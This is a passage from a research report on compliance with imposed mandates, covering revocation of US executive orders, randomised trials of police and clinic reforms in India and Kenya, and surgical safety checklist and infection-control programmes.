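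Kennedy and Rudalevige found that agencies were more likely to respond to specific orders, which fits the earlier results on naming the agency and requesting a rule. Responses also depended on the agency's capacity to comply and on whether it had enough influence to avoid complying. Capacity and influence may be hard to separate, because a large, expert agency with allies in Congress is likely to have both.

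These studies omit draft orders that presidents never issued, because those drafts never get a number. Before a president signs an order, the White House budget office normally circulates the draft among the departments for comment. A department that persuades the White House to drop a draft has resisted more successfully than one that ignores a signed order. According to Thrower's *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Rudalevige devotes a chapter to these unissued orders.

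Studying only signed orders can make agencies look more obedient than they are. Suppose a president proposes 100 orders, agencies talk the White House out of the 20 they dislike most, and they carry out 60 of the remaining 80. A study of signed orders would find that agencies carried out 75 per cent, but the president would have got only 60 per cent of what he first wanted. Some of the 20 may have been bad ideas that agencies were right to stop.

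### How often presidents revoke orders

Most executive orders are never revoked, though estimates of the share that are vary widely. Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, examined nearly 6,500 orders issued from 1937 to January 2021 and found that presidents had revoked about 25 per cent of them. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript about the limits on presidents who want to change earlier orders, puts the share at 31 per cent for orders issued between 1949 and 2013. James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee, in Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (2017), found that later presidents had reversed only 12 per cent of the orders signed by presidents from Truman to Obama.

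| Source | Orders covered | What the count includes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowande and Poznansky | Nearly 6,500, from 1937 to January 2021 | Revocation by any president, including the signer | About 25% |
| *Between Two Fires* | All orders issued from 1949 to 2013 | Revocation | 31% |
| *Between Two Fires* | The same orders | Any amendment, revocation or supersession | 50% |
| Good Authority | 4,244, from Truman to Obama | Reversal by a later president | 12% |

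Most of the gap between Lowande and Poznansky's 25 per cent and Pfiffner and Lee's 12 per cent seems to come from what each team counted. Lowande and Poznansky report that 29 per cent of revoked orders were revoked by the president who had signed them, and Pfiffner and Lee did not count those. Pfiffner and Lee also appear to have left out most of the more than 360 orders that Ronald Reagan revoked at once in 1986, since they credit no president with more than 64 reversals. Without these two groups, Lowande and Poznansky's roughly 1,600 revocations would fall to about 12 per cent of all orders. The match is partly coincidence, because the two studies cover different years.

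Reagan's mass revocation also shows that an order can remain formally in force after it has outlived its purpose. Lowande and Poznansky write in the supplement to their paper that this was true of the vast majority of the orders he revoked, and the White House called the orders "obsolete or inactive". The 75 per cent of orders that presidents have never revoked must include many others like them.

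*Between Two Fires* reports that presidents amended 21 per cent of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013, and that fewer than one amendment in a hundred essentially rewrote the order. A small amendment, such as a one-sentence exemption, can still seriously weaken an order.

All these counts leave out presidential memoranda, which have the same legal authority as executive orders but often don't appear in the official register. Some of the best-known reversals involved memoranda, including those of the ban on American aid to foreign organisations that provide abortions or advice about them. Since Reagan introduced the ban, Democratic presidents have lifted it and Republican presidents have restored it.

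### What a change of president does

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, Thrower (2017) tested the theory that presidents revoke orders from predecessors they disagree with, and that orders last longer if the president signed them while the other party held power in Congress. She used survival analysis, which estimates how the risk of revocation changes over an order's life, and included both fixed features of each order and the changing political climate around it. She found support for the theory. Orders signed when the other party holds Congress tend to be more moderate, and Thrower has since attributed their durability to higher quality and broader consensus.

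Lowande and Poznansky re-examined her data and found errors, including 65 revocations credited to the wrong president. Correcting them left the results broadly similar. They were more concerned that, for each of the main political factors, changing the control variables could make the estimated effect positive, negative or unclear. The most robust finding was that disagreement between the two presidents makes revocation more likely.

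They therefore used a simpler test, and asked whether an order was revoked during the next full presidential term. The average chance of revocation was 11 per cent. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the signer's own party had controlled Congress. Pfiffner and Lee found a much smaller difference when the presidency changed parties. Presidents who succeeded one from the other party reversed an average of 7.8 orders a year, against 7.1 for those who succeeded one from their own.

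The studies' different time spans help reconcile these results. Many revocations are routine maintenance that any president might do, and Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents of the signer's own party made most revocations. Pfiffner and Lee included reversals made decades after the signing, where maintenance would obscure the effect of a change in party. Lowande and Poznansky chose to study the short term, when a reversal is more likely to be political.

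On average, therefore, staff who hope that the next president will revoke an unwelcome order are likely to be disappointed. Even with the extra risk from a change of party, at least five orders in six would survive the following term, although controversial orders are presumably more likely to be revoked. Staff may not need a revocation, however. If the new president never asks about the order, staff can stop complying while it stays in force, and none of these datasets would record that.

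### Orders that are hard to undo

The subject of an order also affects whether it lasts. Lowande and Poznansky argue that some orders produce results that a later president cannot easily reverse, a property they call outcome immutability. An order has this property if it releases government assets that cannot be recovered, moves or alters property, or assigns property or staff to a specific purpose. About 41 per cent of the orders qualified. Presidents revoked 21 per cent of these and 30 per cent of the others. The gap was 6.6 percentage points in the test that looked only at the next term and controlled for political conditions.

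A new president can revoke an order to undo its past results, prevent future ones, or please supporters. If the government has already sold the land or published the secret file, revoking the order won't reverse that. There may also be little left to prevent, because the government had only so much land or so many files of that kind. If so, the only remaining benefit is pleasing supporters, and the new president has less reason to revoke the order.

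Most of the changes required by President Obama's 2015 order on military equipment for American police survived its revocation. The order required police to return certain surplus weapons and vehicles, including grenade launchers and tracked armoured vehicles. Within six months, every agency that had them had removed them from its inventory. President Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the equipment did not come back. The Defense Department had scrapped most of it, and in Michigan the National Guard had destroyed the old armoured vehicles in target practice. In the 18 months after the revocation, the total value of controlled equipment held by police fell from about $1.17 billion to $1.13 billion.

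The same mechanism can defeat a new order. On his second day in office, Obama ordered the prison at Guantanamo Bay closed within a year, but he never managed to close it. His predecessor's staff had gathered little evidence that a court could use, and some of what they had came from coercive interrogation. Other countries were also reluctant to take the detainees. Trump later revoked the closure order but sent no new prisoners there, so neither president's order made much difference at the prison.

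Lowande and Poznansky distinguish irreversibility from policy feedback, though both can protect the same order. If a president leases part of the seabed for drilling, the oil companies will lobby to keep their leases, which is feedback. The drilling is also irreversible, because nobody could put the oil back even if the companies all went bankrupt. *Persistent unilateral action*, a mathematical model of interest-group politics, concentrates on feedback. In the model, a sympathetic president's order can strengthen a weak group until opposition to the group's demands softens.

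In the statistical results, a change of party had a clear effect only on orders whose results were easy to reverse, but the difference between these orders and the others could have been due to chance. A new president may enjoy revoking a rival's order even when doing so changes nothing, as in the police equipment case.

The measure also has problems. The researchers classified orders by what they told the government to do and assumed that it complied. They classified 63 per cent of the orders by searching for phrases in the titles. On a trial sample, two people sorting orders by hand agreed 89 per cent of the time, which is good but shows only that the definition is clear. A more basic problem is that many of the hard-to-reverse orders were finished soon after the president signed them. An order that transfers a piece of land requires nothing more once the land has changed hands, so its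 survival tells us little about orders that need people to keep doing something.

Most safety mandates depend on continued compliance. A testing order has to be obeyed again with every new system, so a successor who revokes it can stop the next test. Lowande and Poznansky also exclude orders that only set out regulations or create task forces, both common responses to safety problems, from the group that presidents revoked less often. Typical safety orders would therefore fall into the group revoked more often. The exceptions are orders that destroy something dangerous or give staff and buildings a new purpose. For example, moving engineers into a permanent testing office leaves a successor more to dismantle than requiring certificates does.

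This is an inference from orders of all kinds, because none of these studies reports separate results for safety orders. Lowande and Poznansky break their orders down by topic, but the topics are broad, such as transport, public lands and education. Their data end before President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked.

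## Randomised trials of reforms imposed on police and clinics

The researchers who studied presidential orders could count regulations and revocations, but they could rarely observe what staff did. In a randomised trial, researchers can visit units that were assigned the reform and units that were not, and compare what staff do. Four such trials, in Indian police stations and clinics and in Kenyan schools, tested reforms that depended on people who had little or no say in designing them. None of the reforms was strictly a safety mandate. Most required staff to do something simple, such as turn up for work, so it is usually clear whether they did it.

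### The police reforms that faded

In 2005 A. S. Gill, the head of police in the Indian state of Rajasthan, asked a team of economists to help find reforms that would improve the force's work and its standing with the public. The public had some reason for its low opinion of the force. When the team sent surveyors posing as crime victims to police stations, officers at the comparison stations turned away just over half of them. Superiors judged stations by crime figures that counted only registered cases, so refusing to register a case made a station look better.

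*Improving Police Performance in Rajasthan, India* (Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial that followed. It covered 162 police stations, more than a fifth of those in the state, which served almost eight million people. Gill's senior officers chose four reforms, drawing on reports by police commissions whose advice governments had rarely taken since 1977.

The trial tested four reforms. The first froze transfers of staff between stations for at least two years. The second gave everyone except the station chief a day off every eight days and rotated duties according to a posted roster. The third placed local volunteers in the station as observers for about three hours at a time. The fourth was a training course, mainly three days on dealing with the public. The team assigned the reforms to stations at random. The freeze applied in 125 stations, and 85 of those also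 had the days off, the observers or both. Another 25 stations served as a comparison. The team told a further 12 nothing about the study and did not visit them until the final survey.

The senior officers had picked the reforms, but the station chiefs had to carry out most of them, and three of the four reduced the chiefs' power. Chiefs had decided who got which duty and who could take leave, and the roster took away both decisions. The freeze stopped them from petitioning for different staff or escaping an unpleasant posting. Observers made it harder to behave badly, at least while the observers were present. Banerjee and colleagues write that the chiefs "had every reason to try to undermine them".

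In five rounds of unannounced visits, surveyors asked two randomly chosen constables at each station when they had last had a day off. They also visited stations in the observer scheme when an observer was supposed to be there.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days since last day off, stations with the reform | 21.2 | 21.8 | 21.4 | 29.5 | 32.2 |
| Days since last day off, stations without it | 29.3 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.7 | 30.3 |
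| Checks that found an observer present | 20.5% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

The days-off reform had some effect for three rounds and then none. Even at its best, compliance fell far short of the rule, which allowed eight days between days off, or up to fifteen in small stations. The observer scheme barely started. Observers were about as likely to be in the station outside their posted hours as during them.

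The stations themselves reported much better compliance. Of those in the days-off scheme, 84 per cent reported some form of rotating day off, compared with 34 per cent of the others, and 91 per cent could produce a duty roster. Many stations also kept sign-in books for the observers, which the scheme did not require. The books were usually complete, even at stations where surveyors rarely met an observer, and the handwriting was suspiciously consistent. Banerjee and colleagues take this as a sign that staff had learned to falsify records, though they call the evidence anecdotal, and the surveyors did not collect systematic data on the books.

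Lack of capacity may explain part of the failure. In principle, a day off every eight days requires about 14 per cent more staff, and the reform provided none. Senior officers thought a much smaller increase would be enough in practice, since many constables already took time off informally. The observer scheme, however, needed no extra officers, and it collapsed sooner. Perhaps the volunteers lost interest, which would not be resistance by the police, but that would not easily explain why the books recorded sessions that apparently never took place.

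### The reforms that station chiefs could not block

The transfer freeze clearly reduced staff turnover but fell well short of stopping it. During the trial, 32 per cent of staff left the comparison stations, against 21 per cent in the stations with the freeze. A senior officer at headquarters had to approve every transfer, so a chief could not remove a constable alone. Transfers continued partly because politicians pressed for particular people to be moved and headquarters sometimes gave in.

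Training took place largely as planned. Chiefs complained about losing staff for several days, but headquarters could bypass them and order named constables to report to the academy, and 88 per cent of those selected did. Training a station's entire staff raised the share of crime victims satisfied with the police by 15 to 19 percentage points, from under 30 per cent. Training only a quarter of the staff showed no sign of a benefit, so the effect may depend on training about half of a station's staff.

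The team first used fake crime victims, whom it called decoys, to measure the other reforms. A surveyor would report a petty crime, such as the theft of a phone or bicycle. If the officer agreed to register the case, the surveyor revealed who he was before the officer could file a false report. If the officer refused, a supervisor phoned the station shortly afterwards to explain. The team then noticed that officers were talking excitedly about the visits, and decided to treat the visits as a fifth reform. Randomising their order allowed the team to compare stations that had already had several visits with stations that had had few.

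At the comparison stations, officers registered 48 per cent of complaints on the first visit. Each earlier visit raised the rate by an estimated 22 percentage points or so. The increase cannot stay that large, since five such steps would take the rate past 100 per cent, and Banerjee and colleagues put it close to 75 per cent after five visits. The officers do not seem to have got better at spotting decoys. Surveyors thought the police had probably recognised the decoys in 3 per cent of visits and possibly in another 15 per cent, and these suspicions did not become more common with repeated visits.

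The police were told from the start that their superiors would not see the results. Under the compliance inequality introduced earlier, a check with no penalty should change nothing, because the penalty multiplies every other term on its side. Either the officers did not believe the assurance, or being caught by a stranger was unpleasant enough to count as a penalty.

The reforms that faded depended on the station chief's daily cooperation. A chief could not stop the transfer freeze, the training or the decoy visits by doing nothing, because headquarters controlled transfers and could summon people to training, and the researchers ran the visits themselves. This is probably the main reason for the difference, but the trial does not prove it. It randomised only which stations received which reform, and the reforms differed in more than their dependence on chiefs. Attending a three-day course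 once is easier than reorganising leave every week, and a transfer freeze mostly requires people to refrain from doing something.

Banerjee and colleagues warn that they have only five interventions to compare, and that some unidentified factor might explain why the one they suggested worked while three of the four chosen by the police did not. They can answer one rival explanation, that chiefs stopped complying once they learned that nobody would punish them. The decoy visits kept their effect even though they never carried a punishment either.

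Only the training continued after the trial. According to *Police Performance and Public Perception in Rajasthan, India*, a summary by J-PAL, the MIT research centre that worked with the police, the state later extended the training to nearly the whole force. The force did not adopt the decoy visits, although they were inexpensive and had worked.

### Exempt days in Udaipur

Two of the same economists had already studied a similar reform that failed in Udaipur, a district of Rajasthan, where nurses staff small village health centres. A 2003 survey had found the centres closed 56 per cent of the time they should have been open, mostly because the nurse was absent. In *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008) tested the district's attempt to get the nurses to come to work.

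A local charity, Seva Mandir, installed tamper-proof machines that stamped the date and time, and nurses had to stamp a register three times on each monitored day. At centres with one nurse, the only monitored day was Monday, when district rules required every nurse to be present. The district health chief announced that any nurse absent for more than half the monitored days in a month would lose pay for her absences, and that a second such month would lead to suspension. The centres that got machines were chosen at random. To measure attendance, researchers made unannounced visits to centres with and without machines, and photographed the nurse if they could find her.

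The scheme worked well at first. From May to October 2006, visitors to single-nurse centres on Mondays found the nurse present 59 per cent of the time at centres with a machine and 30 per cent at those without. This gap is less certain than it looks, because visits to the unmonitored centres began only in September. From November to the following June, the figure was 43 per cent in both groups. By July 2007 it had fallen to about 25 per cent at the monitored centres, lower than at the others. At centres with two nurses, where the scheme covered the newer nurse on three days a week, the gains lasted longer but had also disappeared by the end.

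The official records showed no such collapse. As nurses stopped coming, recorded absences stayed about the same, but two other entries became more common, one of which was "machine problems". Some of the machines looked as if someone had thrown them against a wall. A nurse with a broken machine did not have to stamp until Seva Mandir had replaced it, which it could not do if she was never at the centre.

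The other entry was "exempt days", on which a nurse had official work elsewhere. Exempt days counted as days present, so a few were enough to avoid the penalty without anyone changing the rule or leaving a blank in the register. If two of a nurse's four monitored Mondays in a month were exempt, she could stay at home on all four and still have a recorded absence rate of half, which was within the limit.

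This kind of dilution was hard to challenge, because nurses really did have meetings and vaccination rounds to attend. But the number of official meetings had not risen. What had grown was field activities such as "surveys", which nobody could check, and some excuses that the district health chief had already ruled out reappeared in the registers. The nurses' immediate superiors, at larger clinics, were supposed to verify every exempt day. Banerjee and colleagues could not establish whether these superiors were handing out false excuses or ignoring ones that nurses had made up, because the superiors refused to share their lists. The answer would have made little practical difference, because the health chief was already receiving graphs from Seva Mandir that showed the increase.

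Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the health administrators used exemptions to satisfy both the head of the district and the nurses. The administrators could not easily refuse the district head, who had proposed the penalties, but they also faced the nurses' complaints. Cancelling the scheme openly would have been embarrassing, since it asked nurses to come to work only half the time. With exemptions, the penalties stayed in the rules and everyone was complying on paper, so the district head had no grounds to discipline anyone. This motive is inferred from how the officials behaved, but it fits the timing and the records well.

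Patients did not defend the scheme either. Even in the good months, open centres had on average fewer than one patient present at any one time, and patient attendance did not rise when nurse attendance did. Villagers may have already given up on the centres. The scheme therefore had nobody outside the administration who would miss it, a weakness Patashnik and Zelizer describe in reforms that fail to build a constituency.

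J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that such incentive schemes soon break down from within if supervisors have any discretion over how to apply them.

### A state that would not enforce its own scheme

The southern state of Karnataka tried to remove that discretion. Its health department designed a fingerprint system for rural clinics, raised the money and developed the software before any researchers joined. Staff scanned a thumb when they arrived and left, and a mobile phone sent the data to the state capital. The department capped exemptions at five days a month for doctors, two for nurses and three for other staff. District officials could approve more, but the state repeatedly told them to do so rarely. Dhaliwal and Hanna (2014), in *Deal with the Devil*, followed 322 clinics, and a lottery assigned 140 of them to the system.

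The officials approved almost every extra exemption. The state itself did not use the data to penalise anyone either, although the plan had been to deduct unauthorised absences from paid leave. Hardly anyone began the deduction process, which required sending the employee a formal notice, waiting for an explanation, using up one type of leave and then presenting a case to a director, who would forward it to another department. At one of the first training sessions, an officer from headquarters told clinic staff that she was reluctant to make any deductions. The programme's director scolded officials about attendance in three video conferences, but this had no visible effect on attendance.

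Attendance among nurses, pharmacists and laboratory technicians nevertheless rose by 18 per cent, or about seven percentage points. Dhaliwal and Hanna suggest that these staff did not want their superiors to see them as delinquent. The same explanation would also fit the results of the decoy visits in Rajasthan. Doctors' attendance, which had been only 36 per cent in surprise checks before the scheme began, did not measurably change.

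The state had reason to be lenient with doctors, because a fifth of the clinics had a vacant doctor's post and private practice paid well. During the design stage, officials had raised doctors' monthly allowance of exemptions from three days to five. The fear of driving staff away was partly justified, since doctors and nurses at monitored clinics were less satisfied with their jobs, and those clinics had more trouble recruiting nurses and technicians. The weak enforcement was therefore to some extent a bargain, in which the state tolerated absence to keep staff it needed.

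Partial compliance still had benefits. Babies born in areas around monitored clinics weighed 67 grams more on average, and the share with a low birth weight fell by about a quarter. Dhaliwal and Hanna think better antenatal care may be responsible. But mothers paid more for deliveries and knew less about the state benefits they were due. Staff may have been making up for the extra monitoring by taking money from patients.

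The effect on attendance was fairly steady for ten months and then seemed to shrink. By then the director who had introduced the scheme had left, and the replacements, who came and went quickly, had other priorities. The researchers were also providing less support, and the decline is too small to distinguish from chance, so this is only weak evidence about what happens when a sponsor leaves.

### The same contract from a charity and a ministry

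The Indian trials don't show how much a reform's results depend on who runs it. A trial in Kenya tested this directly by randomising which organisation was in charge. The government planned to hire teachers on fixed-term contracts, which cost less than civil-service posts and which schools could in theory decline to renew if a teacher did badly. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, assigned 64 of 192 state primary schools to receive a contract teacher from the Ministry of Education and 64 to receive one from World Vision Kenya, part of an international charity. The other 64 received none.

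Test scores at the charity's schools rose by about 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a middle-ranked pupil up roughly seven places in a hundred. The effect at the ministry's schools was indistinguishable from zero. An official checking whether the reform had happened would have seen little difference between the two groups, because nearly nine in ten schools in each had hired a teacher at some point, and those teachers were about equally likely to be in the right class.

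The groups did differ in less visible ways. The ministry's teachers waited longer for their pay, and its schools received fewer monitoring visits. A few months into the trial, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country, and the national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for all teachers the government had hired. In September 2011 the government made the 18,000 permanent. Teachers in the trial were not formally part of the dispute, but those working for the ministry had good reason to doubt that they would ever lose their jobs for poor work. Although both groups had the same contract terms, the threat of dismissal was credible only for teachers outside the ministry's group.

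Bold and colleagues describe their findings about these causes as more tentative than the main result. The main result has a weakness too, because pupils at the ministry's schools happened to score somewhat higher before the trial, and the estimate for those schools depends on whether the analysis adjusts for that. The charity also ran a small programme that the union had little reason to fight. The comparison shows that the choice of implementing organisation mattered in Kenya, but not that a charity would have done better with 18,000 teachers.

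### Where trials are hard to apply

In all three Indian trials, the crucial evidence came from unannounced checks by people outside the organisation being checked. Without them, the Rajasthan police would have reported near-complete compliance, and Udaipur's exempt days would have looked like time spent on vaccinations. The sponsors were also keen on the reforms, since Gill had invited the researchers and Karnataka had paid for its own machines. Reforms imposed by a less interested sponsor would probably do no better.

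The four trials are only partly independent evidence. Three took place in India, two of them in the same state and with some of the same researchers. All four concern public services with weak supervision. Where staff usually show up and keep honest records, they may have less reason to resist reforms, and there may be less misconduct to uncover.

A visitor without medical training can see that a nurse is missing, but it takes another engineer to judge whether a software system has been tested properly. The Rajasthan team faced this problem in assessing detective work, so they asked retired senior officers to grade 982 case files. The grades showed no improvement from training. Expert organisations can be checked this way, but it is slower and requires qualified people with no stake in the answer. An auditor could also adapt the decoy visits, for example by submitting a system with a known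 fault to see whether the testers catch it.

Karnataka's doctors, the group on whom monitoring had no measurable effect, are also the closest in these trials to experts whom the sponsor cannot easily replace. This is only one result, and rural doctors with private patients are not much like engineers at a software company. But it suggests that an organisation may struggle to enforce its rules on scarce staff it depends on.

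Trials this size are too small to show whether a rule prevents rare disasters. Suppose a safety rule halves the risk of an accident that otherwise happens once in a thousand years at any one site. Researchers apply the rule at 80 sites, leave 80 others alone and watch them all for two years. If the rule works, the chance of no accident at any of the 160 sites is 79 per cent. If it does nothing, the chance is still 73 per cent, so researchers would learn almost nothing about the rule from a trial without accidents. They could find out whether staff followed the rule, but they would need other evidence that following it prevents accidents.

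## Before-and-after studies of compulsory programmes in hospitals and police forces

A before-and-after study can cover every hospital in a province, including those that would have refused to join a trial, and the large number of patients makes it easier to detect changes in harms as rare as death after routine surgery. But surgery tends to get safer over time even without a programme, and hospitals that volunteer for one might have improved anyway. Researchers can reduce both problems by adding a comparison group, such as hospitals that never joined, and checking whether the two groups' results diverged after the programme began.

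The surgical safety checklist is the most useful case because some hospitals adopted it voluntarily while others adopted much the same tool under a government requirement.

### The checklist in eight volunteer hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Staff check the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the timing of antibiotics, and everyone gives their name and role. *Factors Associated with Effective Implementation of a Surgical Safety Checklist* (Singer, Berry and colleagues, 2024) quotes a surgeon recalling an anaesthetist who used to go through whole operations without speaking. The checklist made this harder by requiring him to speak at the start.

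*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Toronto, Seattle and Ifakara, in rural Tanzania. Each hospital had a local investigator to lead the project and the support of its administration. A minister issuing an order cannot count on either. The study covered 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share with a complication fell from 11 to 7 per cent.

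Compliance improved but was far from complete. The share of patients who received all six safety steps the team tracked rose from 34 to 57 per cent. In one hospital, correct use of antibiotics rose from 30 to 96 per cent of patients while wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent, so the checklist could plausibly have helped by improving antibiotic use. Another hospital already took all six steps for 94 per cent of patients and did not improve on that, yet its complications fell from 11.6 to 7 per cent. The new team briefings, which the study could not measure, may explain the fall, or it may have had another cause.

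The death rates are also based on small numbers of deaths, roughly 56 before and 32 after. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, the death rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could have been due to chance. Staff may have worked more carefully because they knew they were in a study, although results did not depend on whether an observer was in the room.

### Ontario's reporting requirement

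From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Every hospital in a later study had introduced one by September 2010. More than a third began in April 2010, at the start of the first quarter with compliance figures, which suggests that the requirement prompted them.

Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in two three-month periods, one ending three months before each hospital introduced its checklist and the other beginning three months after. The two periods covered more than 215,000 procedures. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, and both changes could have been due to chance. Hospitals reported using the checklist in 92 per cent of operations in the first quarter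 and never less than 98 per cent after that.

A lack of statistical power cannot explain why Ontario did not match the pilot. The odds of death after the checklist were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.03. That interval runs from a fall of about a fifth to a slight rise, so it excludes a fall of a half, or even the fall of a third seen in the pilot's richer hospitals.

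A small benefit remains possible. If the death rate truly fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a study of this size had only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting the change, according to a simple calculation that ignores the adjustments for patients' characteristics. Such a fall would still have meant more than 60 fewer deaths in three months.

*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, by Urbach, Dimick and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2019), presented both sides of the argument about the Ontario result. Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who had worked on the pilot, objected that most of Ontario's operations were day surgery, where few patients die. But among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate fell from 1.71 to 1.58 per cent, a relative drop of about 8 per cent that could again have been due to chance.

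Haynes and Gawande also thought the analysis had come too soon. But the pilot started collecting its "after" data in the first week of checklist use, and most of its hospitals finished within three months. If the checklist could halve deaths that quickly in the pilot, some effect should have shown in Ontario between the third and sixth months. Urbach and colleagues also tried longer and shorter periods and got similar results. The study cannot rule out a benefit that takes years to appear.

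It is much harder to tell from Ontario's data whether staff were ticking boxes without changing what they did. At each hospital a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, typically recorded whether the team had completed the checklist, and the ministry published the hospital's total. The researchers had no independent observations to check those totals against. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape wrote an editorial to accompany the study, and The Hospitalist covered it under the headline *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*.

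Evidence from elsewhere makes it quite likely that symbolic compliance with the surgical checklist was common in Ontario, though nobody has shown how common. In a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, teams fully completed it for only 39 per cent of operations. Colorado hospitals described checklist use as standard practice, but a statewide survey found it inconsistent. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues then had trained staff observe 854 cases at ten hospitals and judged compliance suboptimal (*Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, 2015). In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of education or special programme when they introduced the checklist, rather than simply receiving a form to fill in.

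The pilot may also have overstated what the checklist can do. David Urbach and Justin Dimick argue in the *BMJ* that a halving of deaths is implausible, since modern hospitals already required most of the steps and no single step had been proved to reduce surgical deaths. They cite one randomised trial in two hospitals, which found fewer complications but no statistically clear reduction in deaths. Critics objected that the trial had excluded patients whose teams did not comply. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, found mixed results.

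Either poor use of the checklist or an exaggerated result in the first study could explain the Ontario findings, and both may be true. If a lack of enthusiasm were the cause, hospitals that adopted the checklist early might have done better than those that waited for the deadline, but Urbach and colleagues found no such difference. This is a weak test, because early adoption is a poor measure of enthusiasm.

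At one Dutch hospital, patients' odds of dying fell by more than half where teams had fully completed the checklist, but did not fall where teams had completed only part of it or none. A team facing an emergency has less time for a checklist and a patient who is more likely to die. Urbach and colleagues think such differences between patients probably explain much of the gap.

Some of the people who had promoted the checklist in Canada rejected the Ontario study's method and conclusions in a reply published by Longwoods, and worried that the study would do patients a disservice. One of them had travelled across the country helping hospitals to introduce the checklist, and so knew the programme well but also had a stake in its success.

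### South Carolina and Scotland

South Carolina relied on persuasion rather than a mandate. Its hospital association offered webinars, meetings, team training and coaching, and 64 of the 65 hospitals that performed surgery took part in at least one activity. Only 23 finished what they considered the active period of the programme.

*Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) compared 14 hospitals that had completed the programme by the end of 2013 with 44 others. Death rates in the two groups had followed similar trends before the programme began. From 2010 to 2013, deaths within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38 to 2.84 per cent in the first group and rose from 3.50 to 3.71 per cent in the second. The study reports a 22 per cent difference. More than a quarter of that gap comes from the rise at the other hospitals, which could have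 been due to chance.

The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than the pilot, but the hospitals still chose whether to finish. Patient Safety Learning's *Scaling safety* (2018) reports that hospitals that had implemented the checklist by 2017 had more participation from chief executives and physicians. Hospitals with such involved leaders were probably making other improvements too. Urbach and Dimick point out that statewide deaths showed no effect, and that figure matters most to a government deciding whether to impose a programme on everyone.

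Use of the checklist was again far from complete. Observers in South Carolina saw teams complete at least 80 per cent of the items in about half of operations, according to Singer and colleagues. The hospitals had agreed to be studied and picked their own observers, so the figure for the whole state may well have been lower. Teams performed the checklist better where surgeons supported it. This fits the idea that ownership helps, though surgeons may also come to support a checklist because their team uses it well.

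Scotland had better results than Ontario with a compulsory checklist, which suggests that compulsion alone does not explain Ontario's result. Haynes and Gawande describe Scotland's programme as mandatory but carefully supported. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review, reports that the checklist was associated with a 36.6 per cent fall in surgical deaths (Haynes and Gawande say 39). The data covered all admissions to Scottish acute hospitals from 2000 to 2014. Surgical deaths fell by 0.003 per cent a year before the programme, 0.069 per cent a year during its introduction and 0.019 per cent a year afterwards. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement.

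| Programme | How hospitals came to use the checklist | Deaths | Complications | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot in eight countries | Volunteered | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% | All six tracked steps taken for 57% of patients, up from 34% |
| Ontario | Had to report their use publicly | 0.71% to 0.65%, possibly chance | 3.86% to 3.82%, possibly chance | 98% or more after the first quarter, self-reported |
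| South Carolina | Volunteered | 3.38% to 2.84% where completed; 3.50% to 3.71% elsewhere | — | At least 80% of items in about half of observed operations |
| Scotland | Compulsory, with support | Down 36.6% in relative terms | Repeat operations went from rising slightly to falling slightly | — |

The death rates in different rows are not comparable, partly because Ontario's include day surgery. The Scottish comparison with other patients makes a general improvement in hospital care an unlikely explanation, but it cannot rule out other improvements specific to surgery. The checklist was also part of a wider safety programme, which may have contributed to the result.

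Scotland's result still suggests that compulsion by itself does not ruin a checklist. Support for hospital staff could plausibly explain why Scotland did better than Ontario, but the Scottish study also differed in its years of follow-up and its focus on inpatients. England made the checklist compulsory without giving staff much support. *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery* recounts that a safety alert required all hospitals in England and Wales to introduce it by February 2010. According to Haynes and Gawande, the English health service ended up with very high rates of documentation, but clinically meaningful use was patchy.

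### Central-line infections in Michigan and England

A central line is a tube that doctors place in a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. In Michigan's Keystone project, researchers from Johns Hopkins University worked with volunteer intensive care units on five precautions, including washing hands, disinfecting the skin with chlorhexidine and removing lines the patient no longer needed. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) reported that the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of central-line use within 18 months. The study had no comparison group.

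England's National Patient Safety Agency tried to repeat this from 2009 to 2011 in a programme called Matching Michigan. Some units stayed out, so it was not strictly compulsory, but it came from the top of the health service. Bion and colleagues (2013), in *'Matching Michigan'*, reported that the bloodstream infection rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 days. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* gives the reduction as 60 per cent and adds that units varied substantially in how they detected, diagnosed and reported infections.

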